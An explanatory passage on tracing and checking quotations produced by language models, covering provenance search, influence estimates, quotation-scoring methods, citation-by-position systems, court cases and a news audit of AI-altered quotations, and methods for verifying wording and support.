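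OLMoTrace, built by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), searches trillions of training tokens for the wording of a model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training text in the alphabetical order of the text that follows. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase among four trillion tokens takes about 42 steps. OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of output that occur word for word in the training text, then ranks the documents that contain them, favouring those that share rarer words with the output.

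For the near-quote, exact matching would probably find one long stretch before the wrong year and another after it. The break between them would show a reader where to check. Several changes close together are harder, because they leave stretches short enough to occur in many documents. When researchers renamed the variables in computer code, OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below another search method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. It would find almost nothing to match in a paraphrase that used entirely new words.

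Influence estimates address causes. The most direct test would be to train the model again without a document and see whether the output changed, but this costs far too much to do for every document. Researchers instead estimate how a little extra training on document $z$ would change the probability of output $y$:

$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } y \;\approx\; \nabla \log P(y)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log P(z).$$

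Each gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in the weights that would most increase the probability of that text. If the directions agree after an adjustment for the curvature $H$ of the training error, learning the document makes the output more probable. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so the calculation needs approximations like the one Merullo and colleagues used to rank directions by curvature.

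In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. A text's estimated influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of its key phrases, which fits the reversal curse. The estimates also have difficulty with repeated text, because if a model learned to recite a sentence from twelve copies, removing any one of them might change almost nothing.

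A text can influence an answer without supporting it. A 2025 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues compared influence estimates with ordinary keyword search. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while influence estimates were better at finding text that changed the model's prediction. For example, a page that lists other bridges and their dates could make the model more likely to answer with a year, even if the page never mentions Ostrey.

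## Producing and checking quotations that match their source

Someone who wants to use a quotation from a language model needs to know whether the cited source contains those words and whether it supports their point. They rarely need to know which training text caused the quotation. A source can pass one check and fail the other, and several people have recently got into trouble by checking neither, or by fixing only the wording.

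### False quotations in books, courts and news

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality, contained 26 faulty quotations, as he recounts in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026). In May 2026, five days after the book came out, a *New York Times* reporter asked him for the source of a quotation. The reporter also asked about a remark credited to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never made it.

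Rosenbaum had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and believes that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. The book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, which exposed obvious errors such as dead links but missed some that read smoothly. If a model altered correct quotations during editing, checking an early draft would not have caught the changes, so quotations need to be checked after the last edit.

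In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer tried to correct false quotations by deleting the quotation marks. The lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief, and in January 2026 the other side found invented citations, quotations and legal propositions in it. The corrected brief, filed a day later, kept the false propositions and still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a principle about the financial interests of people who run companies. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) pointed out that this principle does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

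According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court penalized the lawyer but not the firm in November 2026, according to *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

Checking that a cited case exists would not have caught the error about *Perconti*, and it often misses false quotations too. In an earlier dispute, *An v. Archblock*, one side attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real decision. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) noted that the decision was about an arrest warrant, and could not find the sentence in any case from Delaware or elsewhere. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes a lawyer who quoted words that did not appear in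 at least two of the cases cited. The lawyer said that an early draft had kept its quotation marks after the quotations became paraphrases.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about false material generated by AI. It listed 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. By 10 October the total had reached 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Of the 50 newest cases in May, 14 involved false quotations, and in five of those the database recorded no invented authority. Misrepresented cases or laws were about twice as common as false quotations. The database includes only errors that a court noticed and discussed, so it can't show what share of all filings contain false quotations.

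For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in their quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. The answers came from the free versions in May and June 2025, so the rates may be different for current assistants.

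An EBU/BBC toolkit based on the audit sorts the errors into invented quotations, altered quotations, quotations credited to the wrong speaker, and quotations without quotation marks. Some altered quotations follow a different pattern from the Ostrey near-quote. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's wording but kept the number and most of the meaning. It quoted the leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation", while the source had "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation".

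Another alteration changed the meaning of a quotation. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU were "not up for negotiation", but Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet". ChatGPT quoted the words "balanced and fair" correctly but attributed them to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister.

### Getting a model to quote more from its weights

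In recall from weights there is no document to copy, but a user can ask the model to stay close to one that it has probably memorized. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tested this by adding instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions. They measured the result with the QUIP-Score, the share of the output that also occurs in a chosen collection of texts:

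$$\mathrm{QUIP}(Y;C)=\frac{\sum_{g\in Y}\mathbb{1}_C(g)}{|g\in Y|}.$$

Here $g$ is any sequence of 25 characters, or about five words, in the output $Y$. The term $\mathbb{1}_C(g)$ is 1 if the sequence occurs in the collection $C$ and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is the number of sequences in the output. With Wikipedia as the collection, whole Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%. A random sample of other documents scored 17.0%, because many short phrases are common in ordinary English.

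The Ostrey sentence has 122 characters, so it contains 98 overlapping 25-character sequences. If the model writes 1849 instead of 1847, the wrong digit falls in 25 of them. The other 73 match, so the near-quote scores 73/98, or about 0.74. Leaving out the comma after the year gives 73/97, or about 0.75. A correct paraphrase would score close to zero. The score therefore measures how much of the output is copied, not how serious an error is.

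Higher scores did go with fewer false answers. Weller and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of four bands and checked them by hand:

| QUIP-Score | Answers with false content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 12% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 6% |

The last figure represents only three answers. The pattern might also arise because widely known facts are easier both to quote and to get right. If so, making a model quote more would not necessarily make it more accurate.

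Across the models that Weller and colleagues tested, the best instruction raised the QUIP-Score by 5 to 105% compared with asking the same question without it. ChatGPT's gains were near the low end. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised its score from 32.8 to 34.3 and its share of correct answers from 32.9% to 34.8%. Another prompt, which told the model that it had found a direct quote on Wikipedia, also raised the score, to 33.8, but correct answers fell to 27.6%. Prompting a model for exact words can evidently make it less accurate, at least when it has no source to consult.

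In 2024, Jingyu Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of score to train models, in a method called Quote-Tuning. The model writes several answers to each question, and software scores them by how much they quote from a trusted collection. The researchers then train the model to prefer an answer that quotes more over one of similar length that quotes less. This raised verbatim quotation by up to 130% relative to models without this training, while answer quality stayed about the same.

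Both methods reward overlap with a whole collection of texts. A sentence could get a high score by joining phrases from several Wikipedia articles, even if no article contains the sentence or agrees with it. The score also doesn't identify which article a phrase came from. These methods help bring out wording a model already holds, but a quotation produced this way needs the same checking as any other.

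### Copying from a supplied document

If the source is available, software can prevent a model from changing the wording. Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described an early system that did this, GopherCite, in 2022. It searched the web, answered a question and supported the answer with a quotation from one of the pages. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued a passage in the page, so the quotation had to be verbatim.

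Human raters found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on factual questions and 67% on questions that needed longer explanations. When the system could decline the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the rates rose to 90% and 80%. A supported answer could still be false. For example, GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan as evidence.

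More recent systems don't need the model to write the quotation at all. Anthropic's Citations feature, released to developers in January 2025, splits a document into sentences and lets the model point to the ones it is using. Ordinary software then copies the text from those positions into the answer. For the Ostrey sentence the steps would be:

1. The software numbers the sentences of the local history. The Ostrey sentence is, say, number 212.
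2. The model writes its own answer to the user's question and attaches the number 212.
3. The software checks that there is a sentence 212 and inserts its text, along with a link to its place in the document.

The model can't change 1847 to 1849 in the quotation because it never writes those digits. This prevents the small substitutions that Zhang, Gao and colleagues found when models copied long passages token by token. A program could protect quotations during editing in the same way, by replacing each one with a numbered marker before a model revises the prose and restoring the original words afterwards. If markers had replaced Rosenbaum's quotations, no model could have altered them.

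Copying by position can still go wrong in several ways. The model may choose sentence 213, which is about another bridge. If the document is a scan, the software will copy any digits that were misread in scanning. The model also writes the text around the quotation, so it can write that the bridge opened in 1849 directly above an exact quotation that gives 1847. And if the date is retracted in the next sentence of the history, quoting sentence 212 alone will mislead the reader.

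### How often cited sources fail to support a claim

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked the citations of four AI search engines. Only 51.5% of the sentences had full support from their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Newer systems have also had high failure rates:

- Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested answers to medical questions. About 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.
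- In the BBC's part of the news audit, EBU/BBC found significant problems with sources in 47% of Gemini's answers and in 10 to 15% of those from the other three assistants.
- UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents gave false or unsupported information at rates of 17 to 33%.

These rates can't be ranked against each other because the studies counted different things. Wu and colleagues counted both single statements and whole answers, and a long answer has more chances to contain a failure. If each statement had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements would be fully supported about 60% of the time. The audit's category includes missing sources, and the legal study also counted errors of law. All three studies tested systems from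 2025 or earlier, so their exact rates may not apply to assistants in late 2026.

The audit's examples show how a relevant source can fail to support a claim. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited reported that the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. A reader who clicked either link would have found a page on the right subject with most of the same names.

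### Testing wording and support separately

Checking for both kinds of failure takes two tests. The first is a string comparison, which shows whether the quoted words appear in the source. The second is to judge whether the source, read in context, supports the claim the writer uses the quotation to make.

To check a quotation by string comparison, a person or program first has to get the cited edition of the source from somewhere other than the model's answer. Software then removes differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and the shape of quotation marks, and searches the source for an exact match. If there isn't one, the software shows the closest passage with the differences marked. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the software should compare the parts on either side separately and check that they occur in the same order in the source.

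A reader has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, using enough of the surrounding text to see whether the source qualifies or rejects the claim. The reader also checks who is speaking. The quotation "balanced and fair" would pass a string comparison, and only a check of the speaker would show that the words weren't Zelensky's.

Suppose an article claims that the Ostrey Bridge opened in a particular year and quotes the local history as evidence. The two tests give a different pair of results in each of these cases:

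| Case | Quotation in the article | Are the words in the source? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and supporting | "opened to carts on 9 May 1847" | Yes | Yes |
| Exact but out of context | "opened to carts on 9 May 1847", though the history goes on to call this date a legend | Yes | No |
| Altered but faithful | "was opened to carts on 9 May 1847" | No | Yes |
| Altered with a wrong fact | "opened to carts on 9 May 1849" | No | No |

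The writer can keep the quotation that is exact and supports the claim. For the quotation taken out of context, the writer has to remove it or explain what the history concludes. If the quotation is altered but faithful, the writer can restore the original wording or remove the quotation marks and present it as a paraphrase. If the quotation has the wrong year, the writer can't keep either the quotation or the claim.

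Deleting the quotation marks is therefore a proper correction only when the altered words are faithful to the source. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* deleted them from propositions that the cited cases didn't support. A string comparison could no longer detect the problem, since there was no quotation left to compare, but checking whether the cases supported the propositions would have exposed it in both versions.

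Accurate details can also mislead when context is missing. In the news audit, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but ChatGPT left out the source's explanation that only 29 of the events had enough data to assess. The 25 events were about one in nine of the total, but nearly nine in ten of those that could be assessed.

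Another language model can judge whether a source supports a claim, which is much cheaper than using people for long documents. In the study by Wu and colleagues, an automated judge agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. Suppose a judge with that accuracy checks 100 citations, 30 of which are bad, and is equally reliable on good and bad ones. It would catch about 26 of the bad citations, miss about four and wrongly flag about eight good ones. Its flags would help a person decide what to read first, but four missed citations would be too many for a court filing. The judge also needs the source in its prompt, because if it relies on its memory of the text, it may have learned the same wrong year.

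### Why a similarity threshold passes the wrong year

Many programs accept a quotation if it is close enough to the source. There are good reasons to allow for some difference, since scans contain misread letters and editions differ in punctuation. A common measure of similarity divides the edit distance $d$, counted here in characters, by the length $n$ of the longer text:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{n}.$$

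Applied to the whole Ostrey sentence, this gives the worst error the best score:

| Change to the sentence | Edit distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "1847" becomes "1849" | 1 | 0.992 |
| "opened" becomes "was opened" | 4 | 0.968 |
| "had fought" becomes "had not fought" | 4 | 0.968 |

A threshold of 0.95 accepts all three. Raising it to 0.98 rejects the harmless "was" but still accepts the wrong year. No threshold can accept "was opened" and reject 1849, because the wrong year is closer to the original. A threshold also can't separate the harmless "was" from the "not" that reverses the meaning, because they add the same number of characters. The problem gets worse in longer quotations, since a single wrong digit in 1,000 characters leaves a similarity of 0.999.

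Measures that compare meaning might not help much either. If two sentences give dates two years apart for the opening of the same bridge, they still have nearly the same meaning by most standards, and a measure that gives them a high score will not detect the error.

A separate check of details can catch these changes even when the program allows small differences elsewhere:

1. Find the passage in the source that best matches the quotation, and extend it to whole sentences.
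2. List the names, the numbers and the negations in both texts, in order. Dates and units belong with the numbers, and words such as "never", "without" and "unless" belong with the negations.
3. Convert equivalent forms, so that "eleven" matches "11".
4. Send the quotation to a person if the lists differ at all, whatever its similarity score.

The check passes "was opened", because both versions have the same name, the same numbers and no negation. It flags 1849 and "had not fought". It would also have flagged Perplexity's version of the European Parliament's statement, which dropped the word "not", but it would have passed the harmless change from "savage" to "drastic" in the union leader's words. An exact comparison would still flag that change, as it should, because the words were in quotation marks.

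Extending the passage to whole sentences matters because an exact quotation can still leave out a negation. If the source reads "It is not true that the bridge opened to carts in 1847", an article could quote "the bridge opened to carts in 1847". The check flags this quotation because the full sentence contains a "not" that the quotation lacks. It sometimes raises false alarms, since a long sentence may contain other names and numbers that the writer could reasonably leave out. A person can usually dismiss these alarms in a few seconds.

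Keeping the lists in order helps catch swapped names. "Fenn succeeded Harker" and "Harker succeeded Fenn" contain the same names, so a check that ignored order would treat them as equal. However, checking order creates another kind of false alarm, because a passive sentence can reverse the names and keep the meaning.

Some factual errors involve no name, number or negation. In the news audit, Gemini wrote that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling and supplying them. If a model changed "sell" to "buy" inside a quotation, only a few characters would differ and the lists of details would still match, but an exact string comparison would catch the error. A paraphrase has no exact words to compare, so the error can only be found by reading the source.
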